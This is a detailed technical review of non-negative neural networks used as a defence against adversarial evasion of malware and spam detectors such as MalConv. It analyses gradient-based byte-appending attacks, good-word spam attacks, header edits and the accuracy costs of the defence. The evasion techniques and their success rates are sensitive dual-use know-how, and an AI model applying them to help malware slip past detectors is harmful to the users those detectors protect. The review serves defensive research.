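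The network had two hidden layers of ReLU units and was trained on DREBIN, a public collection of 129,013 apps, 5,560 of them malicious. The attack used gradients to choose one feature at a time and switch it on, until the network classified the app as benign or the attack reached a limit. It could only switch on features from the app's manifest, a file that lists things such as the permissions the app needs.

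Kouzemtchenko also tried softer versions of the constraint, because a rule with "C is absent" may be useful when nobody is attacking. These allow negative weights but add a penalty for each one to the error that training tries to reduce:

$$N_1(w) = \max(0, -w), \qquad N_2(w) = \max(0, -w)^2$$

For comparison, he tested distillation, an existing defence that trains a second network to imitate the smoothed outputs of the first.

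| Network | Attack succeeded | Malware missed without an attack | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.7% | 6.29% | 0.21% |
| No negative weights | 0% | 6.29% | 0.75% |
| Best penalty ($N_1$) | 18.86% | 11.15% | 1.71% |
| Distillation (one setting) | 3.4% | 5.4% | 0.5% |

The strict constraint stopped the attack completely, and the constrained network missed no more malware than the ordinary one. However, it would wrongly flag about 75 out of 10,000 benign apps, compared with about 21 for the ordinary network. Kouzemtchenko's conclusion that there was no significant loss of accuracy is therefore too favorable.

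The best penalty did worse on every measure than the strict constraint, which surprised him. The squared penalty, $N_2$, gave no meaningful protection. He suspected that a small negative weight could still do harm if a later layer multiplied its effect by a large positive weight. He therefore tried penalising the units' outputs, and then the individual products inside each sum, but neither helped much.

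Distillation gave little real protection, even though it looks almost as good as the strict constraint in the table. It made the distilled network's gradients useless to the attacker without removing the underlying weakness. Kouzemtchenko gave the distilled network the altered apps he had made against the ordinary one, and 95.3% of them fooled it. This can't happen to the strictly constrained network, because switching on a feature can never lower its score, whichever network the attacker used to choose that feature.

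## What did the first experiments show?

According to the proof, appending windows to a file can never lower its score on a network without negative weights. Fleshman and colleagues tested this by attacking 1,000 malicious files. Of these, 954 evaded ordinary MalConv. Only six evaded MalConv+, though the proof implies that none should have.

### The attack on MalConv

Fleshman and colleagues trained both networks on the same two million Windows files, about half of them malicious, and tested them on another 80,000. Their attacker had white-box access.

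The first experiments repeated Kreuk and colleagues' attack, using gradients to fill an unused section at the end of each malicious file. They used 1,000 randomly chosen files and varied the size of the section.

The attack evaded MalConv 95.4% of the time, close to the 99% that Kreuk and colleagues had reported. Enlarging the section beyond 25% of the file's size had no further effect. For a 400 KB program, 25% is 100 KB, or about 200 windows. Kreuk and colleagues had needed less than 1 KB, but their network was probably easier to fool.

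The other 4.6% of files resisted only because of a rounding error. MalConv gave each of them a score of exactly 1.0. In theory the sigmoid never reaches 1, but a computer stores only a limited number of digits. In the 32-bit numbers that neural networks commonly use, the score rounds to 1 once the logit passes about 17. The slope of the sigmoid is

$$\frac{d\sigma}{dz} = \sigma(z)\,\big(1 - \sigma(z)\big)$$

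so at a score of exactly 1 the computed slope is zero. The gradient then gives no indication of which bytes would lower the score, even if such bytes exist. Fleshman and colleagues point out that a persistent attacker could get around this by working with the logit instead of the score. They therefore didn't count these files as a sign that MalConv is robust.

The same attack on MalConv+ had an evasion rate of 0.6%. This rate must cover only files that MalConv+ detected before the attack, since the model misses about 11% of unaltered malware.

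Gradients are of little use against MalConv+, because no pooled value counts towards "benign". The search can weaken the filters' responses to the new window, but only until the window no longer provides any filter's maximum. At best, the added section then has no effect on the network's output.

### Why six files still got through

Fleshman and colleagues replaced the carefully chosen bytes in these files with random ones, and the files still evaded detection, so the content of the new section had not caused the lower score. All six files were small, and the new section made up half of each enlarged file.

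They traced the problem to the padding token. It is supposed to be neutral, but both MalConv and MalConv+ had learned to treat it as slightly malicious. This was probably because the malicious training files were smaller on average than the benign ones, so they had more padding.

When an attacker appends a section to a short file, the new bytes replace padding tokens. On this explanation, padding counts slightly as evidence of malice, so replacing it lowers the file's score without changing the program. Suppose a file's own content gives it a logit of −0.05 and the padding adds 0.10. The total is 0.05, which gives a score of 0.51, and the detector flags the file. If the new section removes more than half of the padding's contribution, the detector labels the file benign. Only files very close to the threshold could evade detection this way, which fits the small number that did. It is less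 clear how a network with max pooling could respond to the amount of padding.

As a fix, Fleshman and colleagues propose keeping the padding token's embedding at zero during training, so that the token can't provide any evidence. This requires a separate padding token. The version of MalConv in *Adversarial Malware Binaries* pads short files with the byte value 0, so the same fix would also zero the embedding of every real zero byte in a program.

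Fleshman and colleagues say that increasing the section beyond 25% of the file's size made no difference, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that MalConv+ failed only when the section made up half of the resulting file. The first statement may describe the overall curves, where six files in a thousand would hardly be visible.

Suciu and colleagues concluded instead that their three ordinary networks had not learned to use file length, because appending random bytes never helped a file evade any of them. But they appended at most 10,000 bytes, which would not double the size of most programs. They also tested only 400 files per network. If the true evasion rate were 0.6%, they would have expected only two or three successes and could have seen none by chance. Their result doesn't rule out a weak effect of padding on files near the threshold.

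### Byte sequences and spam

Fleshman and colleagues also tested the constraint on a simpler malware detector that looks for n-grams, or runs of $n$ consecutive bytes. They took the million most common six-byte runs in the training files and recorded which of them each file contained. They then trained a logistic regression on these yes-or-no features, with a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero. About 67,000 n-grams kept a nonzero weight.

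The attacker knew all the weights and added the n-grams most indicative of benign files to each malicious file, one at a time, until the detector classified it as benign. The top 41 n-grams, only 246 bytes in total at six bytes each, were enough for every file.

The constrained version was trained without the penalty, because the constraint already pushes the weights of benign n-grams to zero. No file evaded this detector. It has no padding token, and appending bytes to a file can't remove an n-gram already there, so the proof for logistic regression applies directly. Kouzemtchenko likewise got an evasion rate of exactly zero with yes-or-no features of Android apps.

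The two spam filters work the same way, with words in place of n-grams. Fleshman and colleagues trained them on public collections of 37,822 emails from 2006 and 75,419 from 2007, using the 10,000 most common words in each. The constrained filters gave a weight of zero to the words that had gotten spam past the ordinary filters.

| Detector | What the attacker added | Evasion rate, ordinary | Evasion rate, constrained |
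|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | An unused section | 95.4% | 0.6% |
| N-gram detector | 41 n-grams | 100% | 0% |
| Spam filter, 2006 | 7 words | 100% | 0% |
| Spam filter, 2007 | 4 words | 100% | 0% |

Lowd and Meek had suggested that only regular retraining would stop the good-word attack. Fleshman and colleagues compare their constrained filter with a later defence by Jorgensen and colleagues, which had 77% precision and 74% recall on the 2006 emails under attack. The constrained filter had 91% precision and 82% recall, and adding words can't reduce its recall. It also faced a better-informed attacker, since Jorgensen and colleagues' attacker had to guess which words would work. However, a spammer can still avoid or misspell suspicious words, which is much easier than rewriting a working program.

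### Images

Fleshman and colleagues also tried to extend the method to image recognition. Most image networks end in a softmax, which makes the probabilities of all the classes add up to 1. An attacker can therefore lower the probability that the network assigns to "cat" by adding features of a potato to a photo of a cat. To prevent this, the researchers gave each class its own sigmoid output and forbade negative weights in the final, fully connected layers.

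They tested this on four standard image collections, using two gradient attacks of weak to moderate strength. The attacker tried to make the network choose a particular wrong class with at least a given confidence. On the two collections with ten classes, no attack succeeded once the required confidence reached 30%. On the two with more classes, that threshold was 2% or less.

Low-confidence mistakes became more common, though. On the CIFAR-100 collection, the two attacks caused them 93% and 99% of the time. For three of the collections, Fleshman and colleagues also counted an attack as a failure if it changed the image too much, because some "successful" attacks had made the picture unrecognisable. This rule is reasonable, but the results depend on where they set the limit.

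The constraint gave no protection when the attacker would accept any wrong class, even against the weaker of the two attacks. The stronger attack, projected gradient descent, also defeated it when the attacker wanted a particular class. This is expected because an attacker can both brighten and darken pixels, and so can remove evidence as well as add it. Fleshman and colleagues conclude that their method needs more work before it is useful for images.

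Fleshman and colleagues also considered whether the constraint only hides the gradient from the attacker, as rounding did for 4.6% of the files on ordinary MalConv. A common check is to prepare an attack against a different network with usable gradients, then try it on the defended one. They report that such attacks succeeded only 1.042% of the time. This low rate makes hidden gradients less likely, but it can't show that a defence would survive a stronger direct attack, and projected gradient descent succeeded on images. For appended windows, the proof is better evidence than any transfer test because it doesn't depend on how the attacker finds the bytes.

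### Attacks they did not try on MalConv+

In *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020), Raff and his co-author write that the constraint defeats the append attack in all cases but lowers accuracy. They overlook the six files. They also concede that the assumption that attackers can only add content is reasonable but not perfect, because packing can already transform a whole file.

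The experiments on MalConv+ covered only sections added at the end of a file, not changes to the headers, content inserted earlier in the file, or packing.

Changes to the header matter because MalConv gets much of its evidence there. *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* describes an attack on ordinary MalConv that let 52 of 60 malicious files evade detection by changing at most 58 bytes per file, all in the DOS header and within the first of the file's windows. The proof doesn't cover overwritten bytes, but we can't infer from this result how often the attack would work on MalConv+, which may rely on different parts of the header.

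Inserting content earlier in a file causes a different problem because it shifts everything after it. Unless the insertion's length is a multiple of the window size, the network then cuts the rest of the program into different windows, and its filters may respond differently. Demetrio and colleagues tested two attacks that make room for new bytes, one by enlarging the header and the other by moving the content of the first section. Both worked well against the tested networks, although moving the section was less effective against MalConv than against the others.

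In *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge*, Fleshman, Raff and several of the same colleagues (2018) tried a wider range of changes on ordinary detectors. They compared MalConv and an n-gram detector with four commercial antivirus products, which they left unnamed for legal reasons. In one test, they made up to ten random changes to each of 1,000 malicious files, such as renaming a section, adding an unused import, or altering the header's checksum. Only 20 files evaded MalConv and three evaded the n-gram detector, while between 130 and 783 evaded each antivirus product.

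They concluded that the two machine-learning detectors appeared to be immune to this technique. But when the attacker used gradients to choose the bytes, the evasion rate against MalConv was 95.4%, so the 2% in this test reflects the weakness of random changes more than the robustness of MalConv. For the same reason, a low evasion rate against MalConv+ would be weak evidence of robustness unless the attacker had searched for changes that worked.

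When Fleshman and colleagues packed the test files with a popular program, MalConv's detection rate for malware fell only from 97.2% to 92.2%, but its false positive rate rose from 9.3% to 31.9%. They suggest that packed files were more often malicious in the training data, so MalConv had partly learned to treat packing as a sign of malware. MalConv+ could learn this too, since packing would count as evidence of malice. But packing also hides the content that its filters detect, and the proof doesn't establish which effect would be larger. In their paper on non-negative networks, Fleshman and colleagues leave this problem to dynamic analysis.

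They also tested attacks that hide malicious behaviour inside a benign program. Their method built this behaviour mostly from instructions already in the program. MalConv flagged 18.8% of the 13,560 programs altered this way, but it had flagged 17.6% of them before the change. MalConv+ might help because benign content can't cancel evidence of malice in it, but only if its filters recognised the small amount of new content. This may be possible with the right training data, because an n-gram detector trained specifically to recognise the altered programs was 97.6% accurate.

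In 2021, Kargarnovin and colleagues cited three studies that had found non-negative MalConv (MalConv+) still vulnerable to attacks that append bytes to a file.

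## What does a detector lose when it cannot count benign evidence?

A detector without negative weights makes more mistakes on unaltered files than the same detector with them. Fleshman and colleagues expected this, because excluding negative weights removes information that helps to tell malware from benign programs. The loss in accuracy depends largely on how often benign programs share the features that make malware look suspicious.

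### An example with two traits

Suppose trait A occurs in 80% of malicious files and 20% of benign ones, while trait B occurs in 5% of malicious files and 50% of benign ones. The log-likelihood ratio of a trait measures how strongly it points towards malware. It is the natural logarithm of the trait's frequency in malware divided by its frequency in benign files:

$$\ln\frac{0.80}{0.20} = +1.39, \qquad \ln\frac{0.05}{0.50} = -2.30$$

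If the two traits occur independently within each class, their log ratios add. A file with both has a total of −0.92, so the combination is 2.5 times as common in benign files as in malicious ones. An ordinary detector can learn this and call the file benign. Under the constraint, trait B has a weight of zero, so the same file has a total of +1.39, the same as a file with trait A alone.

The table shows how many files of each kind to expect among 1,000 malicious and 1,000 benign files.

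| Traits in the file | Malicious files | Benign files | Ordinary total | Constrained total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 760 | 100 | +1.39 | +1.39 |
| A and B | 40 | 100 | −0.92 | +1.39 |
| B only | 10 | 400 | −2.30 | 0 |
| Neither | 190 | 400 | 0 | 0 |

(The absence of a trait is also evidence. Counting it would change the totals, but not which files the better detector flags.)

If both detectors flag every file with a total above zero, the ordinary one catches 760 malicious files and raises 100 false alarms. The constrained one catches 800 but raises 200 false alarms, because it gives the first two rows the same total. A defender who accepts only 100 false alarms has to raise the threshold above 1.39, and then trait A alone no longer flags a file. A detector with more traits would still catch malware that has a second suspicious trait, but it would miss malware that has only A. Even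 flagging a random half of the files with trait A would catch only 400 malicious files, with the same 100 false alarms.

### Accuracy on unaltered files

Fleshman and colleagues compared the ordinary and constrained versions of their detectors when nobody was attacking them. Each cell gives the ordinary version first.

| Detector | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 94.1% → 89.4% | 91.3% → 90.8% | 97.2% → 88.8% | 98.1% → 95.3% |
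| N-gram detector | 95.5% → 91.1% | 92.6% → 91.5% | 98.7% → 88.5% | 99.6% → 95.5% |
| Spam filter, 2006 | 96.5% → 82.6% | 97.4% → 91.2% | 99.3% → 82.0% | 97.1% → 83.5% |
| Spam filter, 2007 | 99.7% → 93.6% | 99.9% → 96.2% | 99.9% → 94.0% | 99.7% → 93.0% |

MalConv's accuracy drops by only 4.7 percentage points, but the share of malware it misses rises fourfold, from 2.8% to 11.2%. For the n-gram detector, that share rises almost ninefold.

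The 2006 spam filter lost the most. If its test emails had the same mix of spam and legitimate mail as the whole collection, it blocked about 15% of legitimate mail, up from about 5%, and missed far more spam. Its AUC of 83.5% may make it look worse than it is. That figure almost exactly equals the average of the filter's recall and the share of legitimate mail it lets through, as it would if AUC were calculated from yes-or-no verdicts instead of scores.

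Kargarnovin and colleagues repeated the comparison on their own collection, training both networks on 38,977 Windows files and testing them on 9,590. The constraint lowered accuracy from 94.98% to 90.50% and recall from 93.14% to 84.37%, much as in the original experiment, but precision rose from 98.17% to 99.26%. These figures imply that the false positive rate fell from about 2.4% to 0.9%.

This does not show that the constraint made the network better at avoiding false alarms. Any detector raises fewer false alarms and misses more malware when its threshold goes up, so the two networks may have ended up at different points on that trade-off. Kouzemtchenko's Android network, by contrast, raised more false alarms but missed no more malware. A fair comparison would measure recall at the same false positive rate.

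Some of the lost accuracy may have been worth little in practice. Holt and Raff (2024), in *Malware Bytes*, describe their group's first field trial of an n-gram detector, which labelled everything as malware. All its benign training files had come from a clean installation of Windows, so it had learned to look for Microsoft's copyright notice. Such evidence raises accuracy on a test set gathered the same way but fails on other companies' software, and a constrained detector can't learn it. Holt and Raff also argue that analysts treat a file as benign until they find something malicious, and that no feature should count in a file's favour.

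The loss persists under more realistic testing. *More Is Never Less* trained Android detectors on apps from 2021, updated them every month, and measured their F1 scores on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. Constraining the detectors cut the score from 38.1% to 23.9% for a set of decision trees and from 37.5% to 13.1% for a network with two hidden layers.

### Does the loss suit antivirus products?

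Fleshman and colleagues argue that the loss in performance from the constraint is acceptable. Most of it is lost recall, which antivirus companies already accept in order to avoid false alarms. Holt and Raff explain that companies have this preference because every false alarm interrupts someone's work, and users who get too many stop using the product.

The argument is unconvincing because, in the 2018 results, MalConv lost recall without raising fewer false alarms. Its precision fell slightly, and if half the test files were malicious, both versions wrongly flagged about 9% of the benign ones. On a computer with 100,000 benign files, that would mean about 9,000 false alarms. A 1% rate would still mean 1,000, far too many for a product that people run at home, and a 0.1% rate would mean 100.

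The important measure for antivirus products is therefore how much malware each network catches at a false positive rate well below 1%. Fleshman and colleagues plot the full curves of recall against false positive rate but give no figures for this region. AUC doesn't determine recall there either. A detector could catch nothing until its false positive rate reached 1%, catch everything beyond that, and still have an AUC of 99%. From the published numbers, we can conclude only that MalConv+ would catch at most 88.8% of malware at a 1% false positive rate, since raising the threshold can't increase recall.

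Results from other monotone detectors suggest that the loss is serious when false alarms have to be rare. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) compares an ordinary neural network for PDF files with monotone decision trees. The network had an accuracy of 99.9%, and the trees averaged 99%. The network's false positive rate was 0.07%, while the paper gives the trees' rate only as under 2%. If it was close to 2%, the trees would raise nearly thirty times as many false alarms. The collection was small, and the two kinds of model differ in more than the monotone constraint. The same paper reports that the monotone trees of Incer and colleagues detected 62% of later malware in a collection of more than 1.1 million programs. According to *More Is Never Less*, Incer and colleagues put the drop in detection rate at about 13% and regarded it as a trade-off for security.

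Other users have different priorities. Holt and Raff, one of whom co-wrote the 2018 paper, describe government analysts who must rank every incoming file by how suspicious it is. AUC is a sensible measure for them, and its fall from 98.1% to 95.3% means that MalConv+ ranks a benign file above a malicious one about two and a half times as often. Investigators who already suspect that a computer is infected can tolerate false alarms but want to miss as little as possible, so a loss of recall is the worst kind for them.

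Whether the trade is worthwhile also depends on how many attackers append bytes. Suppose a share $q$ of malware carries an added section like the one in the first experiments, where 95.4% of files evaded MalConv and 0.6% evaded MalConv+. The two networks then catch the same amount of malware when

$$0.972\,(1 - 0.954\,q) = 0.888\,(1 - 0.006\,q)$$

which gives $q \approx 0.09$. If more than about one malicious file in eleven carries such a section, MalConv+ catches more. This supports Fleshman and colleagues' view that a detector's accuracy under attack matters more than its accuracy on unaltered files. The calculation uses the threshold from their experiments, though, and it assumes that attackers who fail with appended bytes don't try anything else.

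### Functions that the network cannot represent

Part of the loss follows from the guarantee that adding a feature never lowers the score. Exclusive or (XOR) is true when exactly one of two inputs is present, so adding the second input has to switch the output off. No monotone detector can represent this function, whatever its design. *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?* (2022) uses XOR to show that networks without negative weights can't represent everything that ordinary networks can.

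A particular network may also be unable to represent rules that *are* monotone. One reason is the limit to convex functions that Sartor and colleagues describe for ReLU networks with non-negative weights. ReLU is convex, adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives a convex function, and applying ReLU to the result keeps it convex. For a convex function $z$ and any two inputs $p$ and $r$,

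$$z\Big(\frac{p + r}{2}\Big) \le \frac{z(p) + z(r)}{2}$$

One filter might respond to encryption code and another to code that opens the user's files. Many benign programs do one of these things, so the network should give a logit below zero to the pooled values (1, 0) and (0, 1). By the inequality, the logit at (0.5, 0.5) must also be below zero. The network can flag a file with strong signs of both, but it can't learn that moderate signs of both are more suspicious than a strong sign of one.

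Adding units or layers doesn't help. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (Mikulincer and Reichman, 2022) gives the example of $\sqrt{x}$ between 0 and 1, which is increasing but not convex. Any such network must be wrong by at least 1/8 somewhere. If its error is at most $c$ everywhere, then convexity and the bounds at 0 and 1 imply that its value at $x = 1/4$ is at most $1/4 + c$. The correct value there is 1/2, so the network's value must also be at least $1/2 - c$, which means $c$ is at least 1/8.

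With yes-or-no features, the problem disappears because there is nothing between 0 and 1. Any monotone rule on such features is a list of combinations, each of which is enough to flag the file. A network can use one ReLU unit for each combination $S_r$:

$$z = \sum_r \max\Big(0,\; \sum_{i \in S_r} x_i - (|S_r| - 1)\Big) - 0.5$$

Here $|S_r|$ is the number of features in the combination. A unit outputs 1 if all of them are present and 0 otherwise, so the logit is positive exactly when at least one combination is complete. All the weights are 1, and only the biases are negative. Kouzemtchenko notes that his constrained network is equivalent to a monotone rule of this kind.

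However, the number of combinations can be enormous. Mikulincer and Reichman prove that for some monotone functions, the number of on-off units a monotone network needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, while a network that can also use negative weights needs far fewer. So even when a monotone network can represent a rule in principle, learning it may be impractical.

MalConv+ falls between the two cases. Its pooled values are continuous, so its score is a convex function of them. But each filter also has a sigmoid gate, and a filter with a constant response outputs only the gate's value. If the gate's weights are large, this value is close to 0 or 1 for most windows, and the filter works almost like a yes-or-no feature. So the convexity limit needn't be a serious obstacle, although training doesn't ensure that the filters take this form.

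### Would a more flexible monotone network help?

Researchers have since found several ways around the convexity limit. Mikulincer and Reichman show that four layers of on-off units can approximate any continuous monotone function, but such units are hard to train because their slope is zero almost everywhere. Sartor and colleagues offer two other solutions, alternating activation functions and making all the weights zero or negative. They prove that the second works for ReLU networks with at least four layers, because an even number of reversals cancels out.

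*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) describes networks with several branches. Each branch takes the largest of several sums with non-negative weights and passes it through a small monotone network, and the full network outputs the smallest branch result. Taking the minimum breaks convexity but keeps the network monotone. In *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) use networks that learn a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. They prove that a monotone network needs at most twice as many output values as an ordinary one to preserve which inputs it treats as similar. This result is useful for describing files, but it doesn't let benign evidence lower a malware score.

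*ABBA Neural Networks* describes "almost non-negative" networks that can approximate any function, so they can't be monotone in general. They limit how much a small change to the input can alter the output, which is little use against an attacker who can append any number of bytes.

Two experiments on malware tested whether flexibility helps. Chistyakov and colleagues trained several classifiers on 2.9 million logs of program behaviour. Subtracting their AUC from 100% gives the share of pairs in which a benign program ranks above a malicious one:

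| Classifier | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.0002% |
| Monotone, a single weighted sum | 1.26% |
| Monotone, four hidden layers | 0.79% |
| Monotone, minimum of maxima | 0.62% |

The most flexible monotone classifier made half as many errors as the simplest one, but still about 3,000 times as many as the ordinary network. The earlier steps that turned each log into features were also monotone, so the classifier accounts for only part of the remaining gap.

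The ordinary network had an advantage only on complete logs. When it scored a program after every new line, its AUC fell to 51%, hardly better than guessing, because most benign programs looked malicious at some point before the benign evidence appeared. The monotone classifiers performed as well as before, since their scores are always highest at the end of the log.

In the second experiment, *More Is Never Less* tried four monotone designs for the last part of its own detector and found no benefit from flexibility. A single weighted sum scored 38.4%, and the three more complicated designs scored between 36.4% and 38.5%.

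The same paper points to a more promising change, constraining fewer layers. Its detector turns each feature of an app into a list of numbers, pools the lists by taking maxima, and requires non-negative weights only after pooling. The constraint lowered its F1 score from 48.1% to 38.4%, a loss of about 20%, compared with 65% for the network constrained in every layer. When the researchers pooled by adding instead of taking maxima, the constraint lowered the score only from 37.8% to 36.3%. Leaving the early layers unconstrained therefore seems to matter more than the type of pooling, though the detectors also differ in how they were trained.

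The proof for appended windows needs non-negative weights only after pooling, but Fleshman and colleagues constrained every layer of MalConv+, including the filters. Each of the 8 numbers that describe a byte can therefore push a filter's response in only one direction. Suppose one of these numbers is high for letters. An ordinary filter can detect a letter followed by a non-letter by giving that number a positive weight in the first position and a negative weight in the next. A constrained filter needs a second number that is high for everything except letters. Constraining only the layers after pooling may therefore have avoided some of the lost accuracy. When Fleshman and colleagues constrained only the final layers of image networks they had already trained, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. They also found that training constrained networks from scratch often gave worse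 results, so part of the loss may come from the difficulty of training.

No design can remove the loss entirely. Suppose a benign program has every feature that the detector uses from some malicious file, plus others. A monotone detector must give the benign program at least as high a score, so it can catch the malware only by flagging both. *More Is Never Less* appears to count such cases when it reports that 32% of malicious apps are affected if the detector uses only 10,000 selected features. The share falls to 14% with 100,000 features and to 3% with every feature, but even with every feature the F1 score fell by 20%. A rare string, such as a developer's own web address, can make an app unique without indicating whether it is malicious.

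*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) proves that any detector that resists a given set of changes can be rewritten as an equally accurate monotone detector with different features. The proof doesn't help to find such a detector, because the new features can simply be the robust detector's own score. But it does mean that giving up monotonicity is not a way to keep both full accuracy and full protection. The better hope is to find features that separate malware from benign programs and that an attacker can't imitate by adding content.

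### Pairing an ordinary and a constrained detector

Fleshman and colleagues suggest running both versions, though they present this as an untested idea. The ordinary network would label files unless there were signs of an attack, in which case the constrained one would take over. They propose using low confidence from the constrained network as the signal, because they had observed much lower confidence during attacks.

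Low confidence is a poor signal of an attack that appends bytes. If the guarantee holds, MalConv+ is at least as confident about a malicious file with an added section as about the original. The signal makes more sense for images, where attackers can also remove evidence.

Disagreement between the two networks would not reliably separate disguised malware from benign programs. A malicious file with appended benign content should get a high score from MalConv+ and a low one from MalConv, but so should a benign program with one suspicious trait and plenty of benign evidence, like the benign files with traits A and B in the example. MalConv is supposed to be useful for these programs. However, using its score when the networks disagree lets an attacker make malware look the same way, and using the MalConv+ score instead brings back the false alarms.

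Switching detectors for the whole system, instead of for each file, has other weaknesses. An attacker who sends only a few altered files may never trigger the switch, and the first files of a larger attack get through before the system reacts. An attacker might also trigger the switch to MalConv+ on purpose. Out of 1,000 unaltered malicious files, MalConv catches 972 and MalConv+ catches 888, so the switch would let through at least 84 that MalConv would have caught.

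Flagging a file whenever either network flags it avoids the switch. Appended content can't hide a file that MalConv+ already detects, and MalConv still catches unaltered malware that MalConv+ misses. In Fleshman and colleagues' experiments, this rule would have caught at least 97.2% of unaltered malware. But each network wrongly flags about 9% of benign files, so the pair would wrongly flag between 9% and 18%, depending on how often they make the same mistakes. Raising both thresholds would reduce these false alarms but lose some of the recall that the second network was meant to restore.

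Disagreement between the two networks could still help decide which files to examine more closely. Holt and Raff describe systems that apply increasingly demanding analysis to smaller and smaller groups of files. Running a disputed program in a virtual machine could provide evidence that neither network has, if there are few enough disputed files to run.

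## When does the guarantee hold for a real byte-level network?

MalConv+ trades some accuracy for a guarantee, which makes sense only where the guarantee holds. The proof compares a file's windows with the same windows plus some new ones. It assumes that the network has a single output, that there is no padding, and that every existing byte keeps its value and position. Real networks and files can break each of these assumptions.

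### Two outputs bring the negative weights back

The original MalConv has two outputs, $z_M$ for malware and $z_B$ for benign programs, and its softmax is equivalent to a sigmoid of their difference:

$$P(\text{malware}) = \sigma(z_M - z_B)$$

A pooled value that raises $z_B$ therefore lowers the malware score, even if no weight in the network is negative.

Take the two-filter example again, with pooled values $m_1$ and $m_2$. Suppose training gives the filters weights of 2 and 0 in the malware output and weights of 0 and 3 in the benign output, with a constant of −0.2 in the malware output. Then

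$$z_M - z_B = (2m_1 + 0m_2 - 0.2) - (0m_1 + 3m_2) = 2m_1 - 3m_2 - 0.2$$

This is the ordinary detector again, and the appended window still lowers the score from 0.60 to 0.31.

The same trick works for any last layer. Adding the same number to an input's weights in both outputs raises both outputs equally, so the softmax result doesn't change. If the added numbers are large enough, all the weights become non-negative. Requiring non-negative weights in the last layer therefore doesn't rule out any detector. Fleshman and colleagues warn against softmax for this reason. They cite Chorowski and Zurada's proof that a non-negative network with a softmax output has an equivalent unconstrained form, and they conclude that it should be just as open to attack as an unconstrained network.

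Constraining the earlier layers as well doesn't solve the problem. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, prove that any network of ReLU units equals the difference between two monotone networks with non-negative weights. The key step is the identity

$$\max(0,\, p - r) = \max(p, r) - r$$

Neither term on the right can fall when $p$ or $r$ rises, and the subtraction can be done at the end of the network. If the two monotone networks supply $z_M$ and $z_B$, softmax does the subtraction. MalConv lacks the units the theorem needs, which take the larger of two sums. But an attacker doesn't need an exact copy of the ordinary network, because it is enough for one ReLU unit to pass on the value of a filter that responds to benign content and has a positive weight in the benign output.

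Zimmermann and Loho split networks in this way to explain the decisions of image classifiers. They also trained some networks from the start as a difference of two monotone networks, and one of their two designs slightly improved accuracy on handwritten digits. A "non-negative" malware detector that loses almost no accuracy is therefore worth checking, because its benign output may offset the malware output as negative weights would.

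Raff and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote the 2018 paper on non-negative networks, made this mistake in the published code for their 2021 version of MalConv. They warn in their notes that the code's option for non-negative training is faulty because it permits a softmax output, which they call "technically incorrect", and they ask people not to use the option.

The simplest remedy is a single sigmoid output with malware as the positive class. If benign were the positive class, the constraint would prevent added content from lowering the benign score instead of the malware score. A network with two outputs can also be safe if each input's weight in the malware output is at least as large as its weight in the benign output.

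### Does padding explain the six evasions?

Fleshman and colleagues attributed the six evasions of MalConv+ to the loss of padding, which the network had learned to treat as slightly malicious. This explanation is hard to accept as it stands because the network uses max pooling.

A network that reads 2,100,000 bytes splits its input into 4,200 windows of 500. A file of 100,250 bytes fills the first 200 windows. The next window holds the file's last 250 bytes and 250 padding tokens, and the remaining 3,999 contain only padding. Because these padding windows are identical, each filter produces the same value for all of them, so max pooling gives the same result whether there are 3,999 of them or one.

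Now suppose an attacker doubles the file's length. The file then fills 401 windows, leaving 3,799 padding windows. Losing the 200 padding windows that the longer file replaced does not change any pooled value. Padding may well count as slightly malicious, as the researchers observed, but it counts just as much after the attack as before.

Padding windows would matter only if the new section removed all of them. If an attacker doubles the file's size, this happens only when the original is about 1.05 MB or larger. Fleshman and colleagues describe the six files as small, and 55% of the files in a sample of 200 malicious files examined by Suciu and colleagues were under about half a megabyte.

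The mixed window is a more likely culprit. Its first half stays the same, but new bytes replace the padding in its second half, and a filter may respond less strongly to the new combination. Suppose the mixed window gives the first filter its maximum of 0.9, the new bytes reduce that response to 0.6, and no other window exceeds 0.6. With the constrained detector's weight of 2 and bias of −1.4, the logit changes from

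$$2(0.9) - 1.4 = 0.4 \quad\text{to}\quad 2(0.6) - 1.4 = -0.2$$

The score falls from 0.60 to 0.45 and the file passes as benign, although no weight after pooling is negative.

This would explain why random bytes worked as well as carefully chosen ones. It also fits the small size of the files, since a 20 KB program fills about 40 windows, and its mixed window is more likely to supply one of the 128 maxima than the mixed window of a program that fills 2,000. But it doesn't explain why the files evaded detection only when the new section made up half of the resulting file. At most 499 new bytes fill the mixed window, and the rest go into new windows, which can't lower the score.

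Changes to the file's headers may also have contributed. Adding a section requires a new entry in the section table and an updated section count in the header. These edits change existing bytes near the start of the file, where much of the evidence MalConv uses is located. The proof doesn't cover such changes, and they would lower the score whatever the section contained. Some of the new header values also depend on the section's size, which might explain the 50% figure.

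The published results don't show which of these explanations is right. Researchers could find out by tracing, for each of the six files, which filter's maximum fell and which window that maximum came from. They could also add the same bytes after the last section without declaring a new section, so the headers stay unchanged.

### When a zero vector repairs the padding

Raff and colleagues adopted the proposed fix, an all-zero embedding for the padding token, in all their versions of MalConv, but this alone does not restore the guarantee.

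One reason is that zero may not be the lowest value in the table. If a real byte has negative numbers in its row, replacing a padding token with that byte can lower a filter's weighted sum. Padding windows can also produce nonzero outputs despite the zero row. A filter with biases $b_k$ and $c_k$ outputs $b_k\,\sigma(c_k)$ on a window of zeros, which can be the filter's highest output in the whole file.

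The repair works if real bytes can only add to what padding contributes. Let $u$ be the list of numbers that describes the mixed window before the attack, and $u'$ the list after it. If the padding row is zero and no other row contains a negative number, then every number in $u'$ is at least as large as the matching number in $u$. If the filter's weights $w_k$ and the gate's weights $v_k$ are also non-negative, then

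$$w_k \cdot u' + b_k \ge w_k \cdot u + b_k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sigma(v_k \cdot u' + c_k) \ge \sigma(v_k \cdot u + c_k)$$

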